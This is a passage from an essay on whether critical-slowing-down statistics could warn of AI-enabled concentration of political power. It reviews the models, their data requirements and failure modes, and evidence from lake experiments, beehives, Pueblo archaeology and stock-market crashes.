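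Results from real records can be even more sensitive to the choice of settings. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, analysed 132 points from a Greenland ice core, leading up to an abrupt warming near the end of the last ice age. Autocorrelation rose under some settings, but fell when the smoothing was very narrow or when broad smoothing was combined with a window of at least half the record. An analyst who tried only one combination could have reported either a rise or a fall in good faith.

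The length of the window also affects what a given tau means. Neighbouring windows share most of their observations, so one unusual stretch of data raises or lowers many values in a row and creates what looks like a trend. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, simulated 400 series in which conditions never changed. A tau that exceeded 90% of the results when the window was 5% of the series exceeded only 60% when the window was half of the series, which is a common choice.

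Analysts can guard against this by reporting the result for every reasonable combination of settings and using the same windows for the artificial series as for the real one. Chen and colleagues also recommend a version of the trend test that corrects for the overlap. These steps help little if someone has already picked the most alarming indicator from a long list.

### What has to be true

The derivation assumes that one control parameter changes slowly while the system recovers quickly. *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* (2011) bases its definition of a critical transition on this difference in speed. In the fold model, if λ falls at a rate r, the system lags behind its moving stable state by about r/k², and the ridge is a distance k from that state. The lag is small compared with that distance only if r is much less than k³. When k is 1, r has to be well below 1, but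 when k is 0.1, r has to be well below 0.001. Any constant r therefore becomes too fast as k approaches zero.

The assumption that the control parameter changes more slowly than the system recovers may not hold for AI-enabled power concentration. Voters may get one chance in four or five years to correct a government, and a court case can take as long. If the capabilities that shift power change substantially within a year, the control parameter is changing faster than the system recovers, and such sudden changes can come without statistical warning.

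The disturbances must also be small, independent of one another and of roughly constant strength. Political shocks often meet none of these conditions, since wars and financial crises are rare, enormous and slow to pass. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) shows that when extreme shocks are common enough, the variance may not settle at any finite value, so a measured rise may not indicate an approaching tipping point. Persistent shocks make successive values resemble each other however quickly the system recovers, and *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2021) warns that analysts can misread the signals in this case.

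The system must also have a stable state to fluctuate around. A company whose revenue triples every year has no normal level to which it returns, so the autocorrelation of its revenue can't show whether a tipping point is near. The valley has to get shallower as well. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems whose valley narrows and steepens instead, which makes variance and autocorrelation fall before the change. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that slowing down can also occur with no tipping point ahead.

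Lastly, measurements have to be numerous, and frequent compared with the time the system takes to recover. Most political data don't meet these requirements.

### Thirty yearly observations

A country that became a democracy in the mid-1990s has about thirty yearly democracy scores. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations for each window, so the country's whole democratic history would fill only one window and give one estimate, with no trend to test. Chen and colleagues simulated systems approaching a tipping point and found that the values of tau were clearly skewed towards positive with 2,000 observations, but spread almost evenly around zero with 200 or fewer, as they would be for random data.

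An analyst could instead compare the first fifteen years with the last fifteen. The standard error of an autocorrelation estimate from n observations is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). If the true autocorrelation is 0.37 throughout, the standard error is 0.24 for each half and 0.34 for the difference between them. The estimate would then rise by at least 0.34 about one time in six by chance alone. A real rise from 0.37 to 0.55, which in the table corresponds to λ falling almost two-thirds of the way to the tipping point, would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

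Variance is a slightly better indicator, but a short window hides part of its rise. A system that recovers slowly stays on one side of its stable state for years, and the analyst will mistake its values there for its normal level. If the true variance is 0.5 in the first half and 5 in the second, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, the formulas imply average measured values of about 0.46 and 1.9, so a tenfold increase looks like a fourfold one.

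The result is different for something that recovers within months, such as a government's approval rating. Suppose its recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per month. If the rating is measured once a year, its autocorrelation rises from almost zero to only 0.30, barely more than the standard error for fifteen observations. The variance still rises tenfold, and because yearly values are almost independent, fifteen in each half of the record would probably be enough to detect the increase. But the analyst couldn't tell whether approval was recovering more slowly after each scandal or the scandals were getting worse.

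Measuring more often is better than waiting for more yearly data, since even the 200 observations that proved too few in the simulations would take two centuries to collect. Thirty years of monthly polls provide 360 observations, and the same fall in the recovery rate would raise their autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90. Monthly values interpolated from yearly scores are no substitute for real polls, because they resemble their neighbours by construction. Dakos and colleagues caution that such interpolation can produce spurious correlations.

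## Sudden changes that give no statistical warning

Some sudden changes involve no slowing down beforehand, so better data cannot reveal it. In the fold model, outside conditions slowly remove a system's stable state. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished this from tipping caused by random disturbances, which can push a system out of a stable state that still exists, and from tipping caused by conditions that change too fast for the system to keep up. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) add several more mechanisms, including single large shocks, and expect real cases to combine them.

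### Chance and shocks

If random pushes never stop, they will eventually carry a ball out of its valley even though the valley never changes. The average wait T depends mainly on the height H of the ridge and the strength σ of the pushes. For the fold model, the standard approximation is

T ≈ (2π/k) · e^(2H/σ²)

where k is the recovery rate and H = (4/3)λ^(3/2). With λ fixed at 0.25, k is 1 and H is 1/6. The average wait is then about 26,000 units of time if σ is 0.2, but only about 255 if σ is 0.3. The recovery rate stays at 1 throughout, so it gives no hint of when the escape will come.

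A system that escapes a stable state by chance does so quickly once the escape begins. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) explain that the wait for a large excursion from the stable state grows exponentially with the square of its size, while the time the excursion takes grows only with the logarithm of its size. During the escape, the system moves steadily in one direction, which raises its variance and autocorrelation. Another ecologist, Drake, had suggested using this rise to forecast chance transitions. In reply, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a system with only one stable state, which cannot tip, and selected the rare runs with a very large excursion. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before those excursions too.

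Testing warning signals on past disasters can produce false positives. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that systems that collapsed by chance are more likely to show rising signals than identical systems that didn't collapse. A researcher who looks for rising variance before past coups could therefore find it even if nothing had been deteriorating.

A single outside shock can also tip a healthy system. Hastings and colleagues give the example of the asteroid that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. Smaller shocks can do the same if they come close together. In the fold model with λ at 0.25, the ridge is 1 unit from the stable state, so the system survives a single push of 0.7. A second push of 0.7 within about 1.7 units of time tips the system, because it hasn't recovered enough from the first. Slowing down lengthens this period, so it can show that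 a system has become easier to tip, but it can't be used to predict the shocks.

### Conditions that change too fast

A ball stays in a bowl that someone slides slowly across a table, but it can come out if they jerk the bowl away. The fold model behaves in the same way if its valley and ridge move together at speed r:

dx/dt = λ − (x − rt)²

Let y = x − rt, the system's position relative to the moving landscape. Then

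dy/dt = (λ − r) − y²

This has a stable state only if r is less than λ. With λ at 0.25 and a speed r of 0.2, the system trails behind the bottom of the valley but keeps up. At 0.3 it keeps falling further behind, and the ridge overtakes it after about ten units of time. The valley has the same shape throughout. This differs from a fold because, as *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) explains, a stable state exists at every moment but the system fails to follow it.

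The usual signals can also produce a false alarm here. If the speed rises gradually from zero to 0.2 and stays there, the recovery rate around the trailing position falls from 1 to about 0.45 and the variance more than doubles, but the system never tips. If the speed jumps from zero to 0.3, there is no warning period.

*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in more elaborate models. In an oscillator model, autocorrelation and variance rose whether or not the run tipped. The paper's alternative method fits a simplified description of how the system and its outside conditions change together, then measures its error. The error rose more in the runs that tipped, including in a simplified model of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. But the method needs records of both the system and its outside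 conditions, and there is no agreement on what those conditions are for political power.

### Falling signals and harmless rises

A system can also look calmer as it becomes less stable. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* models a species that gradually loses territory to a competitor. The valley representing the population's stable state gets narrower and steeper, so the population recovers faster from each disturbance, but it is also closer to the point of collapse. In 5,000 simulations, variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, and every population had collapsed by time 871. Halving a valley's width without changing its depth makes chance escapes four times as frequent.

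Expelling dissenters might make a governing party's majority more fragile without producing a statistical warning. The remaining members vote together more reliably after each purge, so the majority fluctuates less from one vote to the next. But each purge also leaves the party with fewer seats. In a 100-seat parliament, a party with 60 seats can lose nine votes and still pass a law, while one with 52 can lose only one. An analyst looking for rising variance would mistakenly conclude that the party had become more secure.

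Rising variance and autocorrelation do not always mean that a collapse is coming. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) modelled vegetation under increasing grazing. By changing how much vegetation the land could support, they produced an abrupt collapse with hysteresis, a sharp but continuous decline, and a gradual decline. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gradual one. They concluded that the signals show growing sensitivity to disturbance, but not what kind of change is coming or when.

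A slower recovery from political crises might precede a dictatorship, or only a weaker government that voters can replace at the next election. Analysts couldn't distinguish the two from the slower recovery alone, and this seriously limits its use as a warning of power concentration.

### Looking in the wrong place

The available measurements of a society may mostly track parts of it that are not approaching a tipping point. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyse a quantity that mixes a system approaching a fold, a type of tipping point, with unrelated, stable fluctuations. The approaching collapse dominates this quantity very close to the tipping point, but until then the stable fluctuations can hide it.

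Unrelated fluctuations in a measured quantity can hide a rise in variance. In the fold model with σ at 1, the variance rises by two-thirds, from 0.5 to 0.83, as λ falls from 0.25 to 0.09. If the measured quantity also contains unrelated fluctuations with a variance of 10, its total variance rises by only 3%, from 10.5 to 10.83. A democracy index that averages dozens of items could hide the failure of one court in the same way. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a lack of clear signals isn't evidence of safety.

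Extra complexity can also strengthen the signals. In the same analysis, autocorrelation rises faster near the tipping point when the system has inertia, and variance rises faster when disturbances are persistent. But persistent disturbances also make variance harder to estimate, so the analyst needs longer windows of data and may not detect the rise any sooner.

Even in the right system, signs of weakness may appear in only one variable. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of juvenile animals, adults and predators in which the warning signals appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only if the disturbances affected juveniles alone. The political equivalent would be a government whose hold on the army was weakening while its poll ratings, budget and court record fluctuated as usual.

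Warning signs can also fail when one system's collapse triggers another's. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, simulated a slow upstream system that influences a faster downstream one. They extrapolated the trend in each system's recovery rate to predict whether it would tip within a set time. Predictions for a system like the upstream one were good close to its tipping point but much worse when made further in advance. Predictions for the downstream system were no better than random when the upstream system affected it only while tipping, because the pressure on the downstream system didn't change until the upstream collapse had begun.

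Suppose AI slowly undermines a country's largest industry until it collapses, and the president uses the resulting unrest to suspend parliament. Economists might see the industry weakening for years, but measures of parliament's independence would show nothing unusual until the unrest began. That might leave a few weeks to respond.

Extrapolation can also raise false alarms. In another simulation, Ashwin and colleagues raised the outside pressure almost to the threshold and then lowered it. The system was losing stability as the pressure rose, and the trend pointed to a collapse, but none followed.

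### How speed shortens the warning

In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) measured how the speed of change affects the time available to respond. They blew air through a metre-long tube containing an electrically heated wire mesh. When they raised the heating power in small steps, violent sound waves began at about 600 watts. They then raised the voltage continuously at different speeds, up to 240 millivolts a second, and recorded the air pressure 10,000 times a second.

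Autocorrelation passed their alarm threshold well before the sound grew loud, while variance rose only at about the same time as the sound. The warning time τ shrank as the rate of change r increased, roughly as

τ ∝ r^(−0.76)

Heating ten times as fast therefore cut the warning time to about a sixth. It didn't fall to a tenth because the gap in power between the alarm and the onset was larger under faster heating.

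The exponent probably doesn't carry over to other systems. Pavithran and Sujith got a different one from their mathematical model of the tube, and the onset of oscillations isn't a fold. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, since faster change leaves less time between any given alarm level and the event. The researchers also had far more data than anyone has about a government.

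### Matching the routes to the types of change

The three routes to AI-enabled power concentration are a sudden seizure of power, the gradual removal of checks by an elected government, and economic dominance through a lead in AI. Each resembles a different kind of tipping, though none of the analogies is exact.

A coup resembles a shock or a chance escape in that it is brief and can topple a stable government, but its timing isn't random, because plotters wait until the government is weak. Slow recovery from scandals or protests might therefore show that a government has become a more attractive target, but it wouldn't show when anyone would act.

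AI could make a coup easier without affecting even that signal. In the earlier example of the dictator's army, automation made an illegal order much more likely to succeed without changing the dictator's popularity. In the model, automation lowered the ridge, but opinion polls would have measured a different part of the landscape. The number of people whose cooperation an order requires would be more informative than any fluctuation in the polls.

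If a seizure of power resembles a chance escape, the old stable state still exists afterwards, so another disturbance could in principle carry the system back. A new ruler can make this less likely by suppressing disturbances, for instance with surveillance that stops protests before they spread. In the calculation above, reducing σ from 0.3 to 0.2 lengthened the average wait for an escape about a hundredfold.

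A race to develop more capable AI looks like rate-driven change if institutions could adapt to the same capabilities given more time. For example, a legislature might be able to regulate automated weapons in thirty years but not in three. In that case, slowing the race would prevent the concentration of power. But if AI removes workers' and soldiers' leverage however slowly it advances, as *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests it might, the danger depends on the level of capability, and slowing down would only postpone it. It is unknown which of these is true, and current trends can't settle the question because the level of capability and the speed of progress are rising together.

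Economic dominance may involve no tipping point. In Forethought's simplest growth model, where two economies grow without trading, the larger one pulls ahead from the start. Even if they start equal, any small advantage grows. There is no stable balance of power to return to after a disturbance, so critical slowing down can't serve as a warning. The leader's share of output is a more direct indicator.

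The slow erosion of checks on power fits the standard theory best. Each captured court or broadcaster can make the next abuse harder to correct, and this feedback could weaken recovery. An analyst could look for weakening recovery directly by timing how long courts, journalists and voters take to reverse each abuse.

Even here, the fit is doubtful, because a democratic decline can be over before voters get a chance to correct it. Courts and newspapers can react faster than voters, so slowing might appear in their responses but not in election results. The disturbances are also not random, because a government that meets resistance can pause, choose an easier target and return later, which would make the courts appear to recover quickly.

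If erosion did follow the fold model, it could still be reversed for a while after crossing the tipping point, so the speed of the fall would matter as much as the location of the threshold. With λ at −0.01, just past the fold, x takes about 27 units of time to fall from 0.5 to −0.5, and restoring λ to 0.25 before then would let the system recover. Hastings and colleagues similarly argue that quick action might rescue coral reefs even after they have begun to collapse.

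### Whether societies have alternative stable states

All this assumes that a society has at least two stable states, one with power widely spread and another with power concentrated. Boettiger and colleagues describe laboratory experiments that found evidence of a fold, a threshold at which a stable state disappears, in yeast and cyanobacteria. Similar experiments can't be done on countries, because nobody can run the same country repeatedly under controlled conditions.

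Poland's difficulty in restoring its courts looks like hysteresis, in which the courts would stay captured even if the earlier political conditions returned. It could also be slow repair towards a single stable state, in which case the courts would eventually recover under those conditions. Researchers can rarely tell which it is, because political conditions seldom stay the same for long enough.

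It is equally unclear why some countries move back and forth between democracy and autocracy. Strong disturbances might be pushing them between two stable states, or the countries might be drifting without any stable state to hold them. If they are drifting, there is no tipping point to detect, and nothing prevents the drift from reversing.

Hastings and colleagues describe another possibility, the long transient, in which a system looks stable for a very long time and then changes abruptly, even though outside conditions haven't changed recently. Most of today's democracies are less than a century old, so their record is too short to rule this out.

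## How the signals have performed in lakes, beehives and ancient societies

Lakes are good places to test early warning signals because ecologists can push one lake towards a sudden change and leave a similar one alone for comparison. These experiments are the best evidence that the signals work outside computers and laboratory tanks. The signals have done much worse on ordinary monitoring data. The few studies of human societies all started from a collapse or upheaval that archaeologists already knew about.

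### Experiments on whole lakes

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added largemouth bass to Peter Lake in northern Michigan over three years. The lake was full of small fish that ate its water fleas. More bass would mean fewer small fish, so the water fleas could multiply and eat more of the algae. For comparison, the researchers added no fish to neighbouring Paul Lake, which had the same weather. Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. Because this lead time is measured to the end of the change, it may include part of the change itself.

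In 2015 Michael Pace, who had worked on the first experiment, led another in which his team used the signals to decide when to act. They fertilised Peter Lake every day to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, which can be toxic, and stopped when the indicators exceeded limits they had set beforehand. They again left Paul Lake unfertilised, and they fertilised a third lake throughout. According to the University of Virginia, algal growth in Peter Lake quickly declined after they stopped, until conditions resembled those in Paul Lake, while a large bloom formed in the third lake. Pace said in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

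This is unusually good evidence because the researchers set the limits in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the result. But it doesn't show that the warning was necessary, since stopping the fertiliser a week earlier, without any signal, would presumably have worked too.

Because both teams had chosen the pressure on the lake, they also knew which lake was likely to change and roughly how, which forecasters rarely know. They could measure the lake as often as they liked. *Time scale of resilience loss*, a later analysis of the 2015 experiment, uses readings of algal fluorescence taken every five minutes over 119 days, or about 34,000 readings per lake, though many of these add little because algae barely change in five minutes. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledged that such intense monitoring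 may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

Pace added that the warnings help only if someone can quickly cut the flow of nutrients or treat the algae, and he thought it would be better to cut the nutrients from the start. His team could relieve the pressure on Peter Lake in a day by no longer adding fertiliser, but no government could withdraw AI from its army or civil service that fast.

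Measuring many places at once may partly make up for a short record. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) compared different spots on a fertilised lake. Before the algal bloom, the variance across the lake and the similarity between neighbouring spots changed as expected, and no such changes appeared in an unfertilised lake. The political equivalent would be comparing hundreds of courts or towns in the same year, though this would be less informative if the courts or towns were all reacting to the same order from the capital.

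### Nine lakes without an experiment

Most ecological records come from routine monitoring. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the main warning methods on such records from nine lakes in Asia, Europe and North America, including lakes where nothing dramatic had happened.

The researchers first checked which lakes had passed a tipping point of the kind the theory describes. To qualify, the amount of plankton had to jump both over time and when plotted against water temperature and nutrients. It also had to cluster around two separate levels and show signs of hysteresis. They tested the drifting algae and the tiny animals in each lake separately, which made 18 cases. Only four qualified, each in a different lake, so one part of a food web can pass a tipping point while another part doesn't. Earlier research had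 reported a sudden shift in Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, but neither group there met the criteria.

O'Brien and colleagues had 44 time series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. For each method, they then chose the smoothing and seasonal adjustment that worked best on the 44, so the results probably overstate how well the methods perform.

The most accurate method combined several series and raised an alarm when an indicator crossed a threshold as new data arrived. It was right 59% of the time on monthly data (uncertainty range 38% to 77%) and 71% of the time on yearly data (47% to 87%). Both ranges include 50%, so neither result is clearly better than a coin toss. The usual method of looking for a trend in a moving window over a single series was right only 29% of the time on yearly data.

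They also tried EWSNet, a neural network trained to recognise tipping points. On monthly data it caught 92% of the changes but gave false alarms in 80% of the unchanged series. A version trained on differently scaled data had a hit rate of 12% and a false alarm rate of 23%, so it was more likely to raise an alarm when no change was coming than when one was. The indicator with the best balance between hits and false alarms caught 62% of the changes in monthly data and gave false alarms in 51% of the unchanged series.

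These results may understate how well the signals work, because many of the series tracked a single genus of plankton, and a genus with little part in the transition has no reason to recover more slowly. O'Brien and colleagues accept this. They also note that they deliberately did not tune EWSNet to the system in question, as its developers recommend. But choosing the right genus or tuning the network requires a good model of the lake, which most lake managers don't have.

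### Ten beehives

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) used records from ten beehives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites had infested five of the colonies, which eventually collapsed. Beekeepers had treated the other five, which survived and served as a comparison group. Sensors inside the hives recorded the temperature every 20 minutes, providing plenty of data. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, so the temperature gives some idea of how the colony is doing.

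Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy ones too. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for an indicator that does no better than chance.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

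A value below 0.5 means the signal tended to be stronger in the hives that survived. The daily minimum temperature, which had done well in earlier research, scored 0.48. These figures are all rough because they come from only ten colonies, but none suggests a reliable warning signal.

Even the best indicator, a falling mean, was hard to use. Proverbio and colleagues set the alarm threshold that best separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived, and noted when each hive first stayed above it for five days. With the 20-minute readings, the alarm went off in all ten hives. The median date was 20 September for the colonies that collapsed and 23 September for those that survived. With daily averages, it went off in all five surviving colonies and missed two of the five that collapsed. Proverbio and colleagues still think an imperfect alert a month ahead could help a beekeeper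 if it prompts a cheap precaution.

The signals failed even though the theory applies to bee colonies. In standard mathematical models, recovery slows as the death rate of foraging bees approaches a critical value. But when the researchers simulated one of these models, a year of data produced no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled it. A significant signal took about 1,600 days to emerge, while mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

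In these models the colony shrinks steadily to nothing as the death rate rises, whereas a system at a fold drops suddenly from a healthy level. This may be why the average gave a better warning than the fluctuations around it. If checks on power also weaken steadily, the number of court orders a government obeys could be a more useful indicator than the variance of that number.

### Why the published record looks better

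A 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues gives a much more favourable impression. They found 229 publications that applied an indicator to real data, and classed about 68% as positive, 25% as mixed and 3% as negative. They classed none of the social science studies as negative.

The review and the lake test measured different things. The review counted a study as positive if it identified a warning, and most studies looked back at systems that had already tipped. The 68% is therefore closer to a hit rate than a measure of accuracy, and it leaves out false alarms. EWSNet would have been a success on the monthly lake data by the review's standard.

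Researchers and journals also tend to publish positive results more often than negative ones. Suppose 100 teams test a worthless indicator that rises by chance in 20% of cases. Twenty teams see a rise and publish it. If only eight of the other 80 publish, 20 of the 28 published studies (71%) will be positive. These numbers are invented, but most published studies of a real indicator could likewise be positive even if it had no value.

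One pattern in the review fits this explanation. Dakos and colleagues counted 65 kinds of indicator, and researchers had used 44 of them only once. The rarely used ones mostly had positive results, while common ones such as variance and autocorrelation had results of every kind. The rare indicators may be better, since researchers often design them for one system, or they may only look better because nobody has tried them on a second case.

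Real differences between the systems may also explain part of the gap. Experimenters can make a tank or lake meet the theory's conditions, whereas only four of the 18 cases in the nine lakes appeared to involve a critical transition. But these differences can't explain the whole gap, because the 44 changing series came from those four cases, and most indicators did little better than chance on them.

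Dakos and colleagues themselves cite hindsight, publication bias and the simplicity of laboratory systems as reasons for caution. They still think the signals are useful for comparing similar ecosystems, so that the slowest to recover can be protected first. This only requires the signals to rank ecosystems correctly, not to predict when any of them will collapse.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Choosing cases by their outcome causes a further problem, which *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* introduces with a criminal trial in California. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The defendant matched it and the lower courts found him guilty, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. The mistake was to treat the chance that an innocent person would match as the chance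 that a matching person was innocent. If a description fits one person in a million and ten million people could have committed the crime, about ten people fit it, and at least nine of them are innocent.

In the study of warning signals, the "innocent" system is a stable one that collapses by chance. Such systems are more likely to show rising signals than identical ones that survive. The paper's evidence came from simulated animal populations that died out if they fell below a critical size. Conditions never changed, but 266 of the populations still died out by chance.

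According to the paper, each of these populations was still more likely to recover than to collapse when the warning appeared, so its later collapse does not show that the warning was correct. An analyst who saw the same warning in a population whose outcome was still undecided would usually be wrong to predict collapse. Experiments avoid the problem because researchers observe every tank or lake they set up, whether or not it collapses.

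Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how severe the trade-off is between false alarms and missed events. They used data from a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas heading for a crash, and an Antarctic ice core that records the start of an ice age. They fitted two equations to each dataset, one for a stable system and one for a system approaching a fold. They then generated 500 artificial series from each equation and checked how well a trend in variance could tell the two sets apart. They also tried a more demanding method, which compares how well the two equations fit a series.

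| Data | Observations | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms: variance | Same, by comparing equations | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: variance | Same, by comparing equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An indicator that catches 5% of crashes and gives false alarms in 5% of stable systems is worthless at that threshold. Variance performed this way on both real data sets, even though the artificial series came from the equations that the theory assumes. Using 121 observations instead of 16 did not help. Comparing equations worked far better on the ice core, but that method requires an equation for how the system fails. Boettiger and Hastings also show a stable simulated system whose autocorrelation rose by chance with a Kendall's tau of 0.7,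 which many analysts would take for a clear warning.

### Societies that had already changed

Few societies left regular measurements from the decades before they collapsed, so researchers use archaeological evidence. They estimate the population of Neolithic Europe from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more material behind. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that the combined dates correlate with the age structure of the dead in cemeteries, which supports this assumption. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that the population in most regions boomed after the first farmers arrived and declined within a few hundred years.

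Downey, Haas and Shennan reported in 2016 that autocorrelation and variance rose before the decline in seven of nine regions. Radiocarbon dates are accurate only to within decades or more, which by itself makes neighbouring values resemble each other, but they used simulations to argue that this did not explain the rise.

Tree rings are much more precise, because they can show the exact year someone felled a tree. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) counted the trees that Pueblo farmers in what is now the south-western United States cut for building between about 500 and 1300. Construction boomed and collapsed several times, and after the collapses people adopted new pottery, architecture and settlement patterns. Scheffer and colleagues analysed five of these transformations. They marked the start of each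 collapse by eye, discarded the data after that point, removed the long-term trend and usually calculated the signals in a 60-year window.

Autocorrelation and variance rose together before four of the five transformations. The probability of such a set of rises occurring by chance was estimated at 0.0038, based on 1,000 randomised versions of each series. Drought alone did not explain the transformations, since bad years for maize occurred throughout and often did not lead to one.

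The exception was the last transformation, in the late 1200s. The signals before it were erratic, and it ended with all the remaining farmers emigrating from the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the series may have been too short, or that drought and outside pressure drove this change while internal weakness drove the others. Either way, the exception matters for a study of irreversibility because people started building in the region again after the four earlier transformations, but the farmers did not come back after this one. This single case is discouraging, but it can't show that signals tend to miss permanent changes.

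Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, did find a warning before people left Mesa Verde, in the same region, using a different measure. They compared Mesa Verde with Zuni, to the south, where people stayed but moved from scattered houses into large planned towns between about 1260 and 1300. Using surveys of over 2,500 dwellings, they calculated how much settlements differed in size during each 50-year period. The differences grew before both changes. Differences in the size of public plazas grew sharply only at Mesa Verde. Spielmann and colleagues interpret this as a sign of divided religious and political institutions.

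These results are only loosely connected to critical slowing down, because differences between settlements at one time are not fluctuations around a stable state, and the data were too coarse to calculate autocorrelation over time. At Zuni, the differences grew because the first few large towns had appeared, so the change had already begun when the supposed warning appeared.

Spielmann and colleagues also point out that people at Zuni gave up ritual buildings with restricted access, while people at Mesa Verde kept them. Their counts show that this contrast came too late to be a warning. In the mid-1200s, such buildings made up 47% of communal structures at Zuni and 49% at Mesa Verde. The share fell to zero at Zuni only after 1275, when the move into towns was well under way.

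All these studies began with changes that archaeologists already knew about. The usual method almost requires this, because the analyst needs to know where to cut off the series. Someone alive at the time would not have known when the period would end, so they would have had to recalculate the trend every year, and each recalculation would have been another chance for a false alarm. The randomised series show how often chance produces a rising trend, but not how often the signals rose in real societies that then carried on as before.

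Mesa Verde suggests that this could happen. Settlement sizes there began to diverge in the 1000s and stayed unequal. Almost all of the 1100s were dry, yet there was no radical social or demographic change. The region's people left nearly two hundred years after the divergence began. Spielmann and colleagues connect the divergence with a reorganisation of settlements before the departure, but an observer in 1100 could not have known whether to expect a reorganisation, an exodus or neither.

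A fairer test would choose regions for the quality of their records and include those where nothing collapsed. Analysts would work through each record decade by decade, without knowing what came next, and commit to an alarm threshold in advance, as Pace's team did at Peter Lake.

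## How warnings have performed before financial crises

Financial records have much that lake and archaeological records lack: daily stock prices going back more than a century, crises in dozens of countries, and coverage of the many years without a crisis. Some researchers have searched market prices for signs of critical slowing down, as ecologists do with plankton counts. Others measure accumulated vulnerability, meaning weaknesses such as heavy debt that build up over years and, according to some theory of how crises arise, make a crisis more likely.

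### Share prices before crashes

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) analysed the daily closing values of the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. It used the standard moving-window method, with a 500-day window, and measured trends over the 250 days before each crash. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. The pattern was broadly the same in the S&P 500, the NASDAQ, and the main German and British indices.

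Stronger disturbances raise variance but not autocorrelation, so Guttal and colleagues concluded that shocks to the markets had grown larger until one caused a crash, and that the markets had not been approaching a tipping point.

Guttal and colleagues then looked for similar rises across 115 years of the Dow, counting an alarm whenever Kendall's tau for variability passed 0.9. Of the 16 alarms, five came before the four big crashes, four came before lesser crises, and seven were false. This count is generous, because one of the hits is a crisis in Israel in October 1983, which American share prices would not be expected to predict. By the dates they list, the successful alarms began from eight weeks to more than four years before the event. The seven false alarms lasted about eight years in total.

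They also examined prices up to September 2015 and found that variability was rising strongly in the NASDAQ and the German index. They argued that the rise could indicate an impending crisis if it continued for a few months. Share prices fell in early 2016 but recovered, and no financial crisis followed.

Diks, Hommes and Wang ran a stricter test and got weaker results in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (2018). They studied Black Monday in 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the crisis of 2008. They used six series, including a measure of the credit risk that banks saw in one another, and examined the last 200 and the last 500 trading days before each fall. For every series they measured trends in autocorrelation, standard deviation and mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear links between one day and the next. They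 tested these trends against 1,000 artificial price histories built by redrawing the daily price changes at random.

Only two of the 36 tests found a trend significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. One, in mutual information before 2008, disappeared after the researchers corrected for a change in the spread of the data. The other was a rise in autocorrelation over the 200 days before Black Monday, but autocorrelation fell over the 500 days before the same crash. None of the 12 tests for rising variability, the signal Guttal and colleagues had found, reached the 5% level. Diks and colleagues suggest that differences in the crises studied, window lengths and statistical methods may explain the disagreement.

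Share prices may be the wrong kind of data because today's price is roughly yesterday's price plus an unpredictable change. Autocorrelation is therefore close to 1 even in calm periods, and the price has no normal level to return to. Diks and colleagues add that a market consists of "atoms that can think". Traders act on what they expect, so a warning that enough of them believed could set off the crash. Politicians and generals also act on what they expect, so a public warning of a coup would face the same difficulty.

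### Exchange rates every 15 seconds

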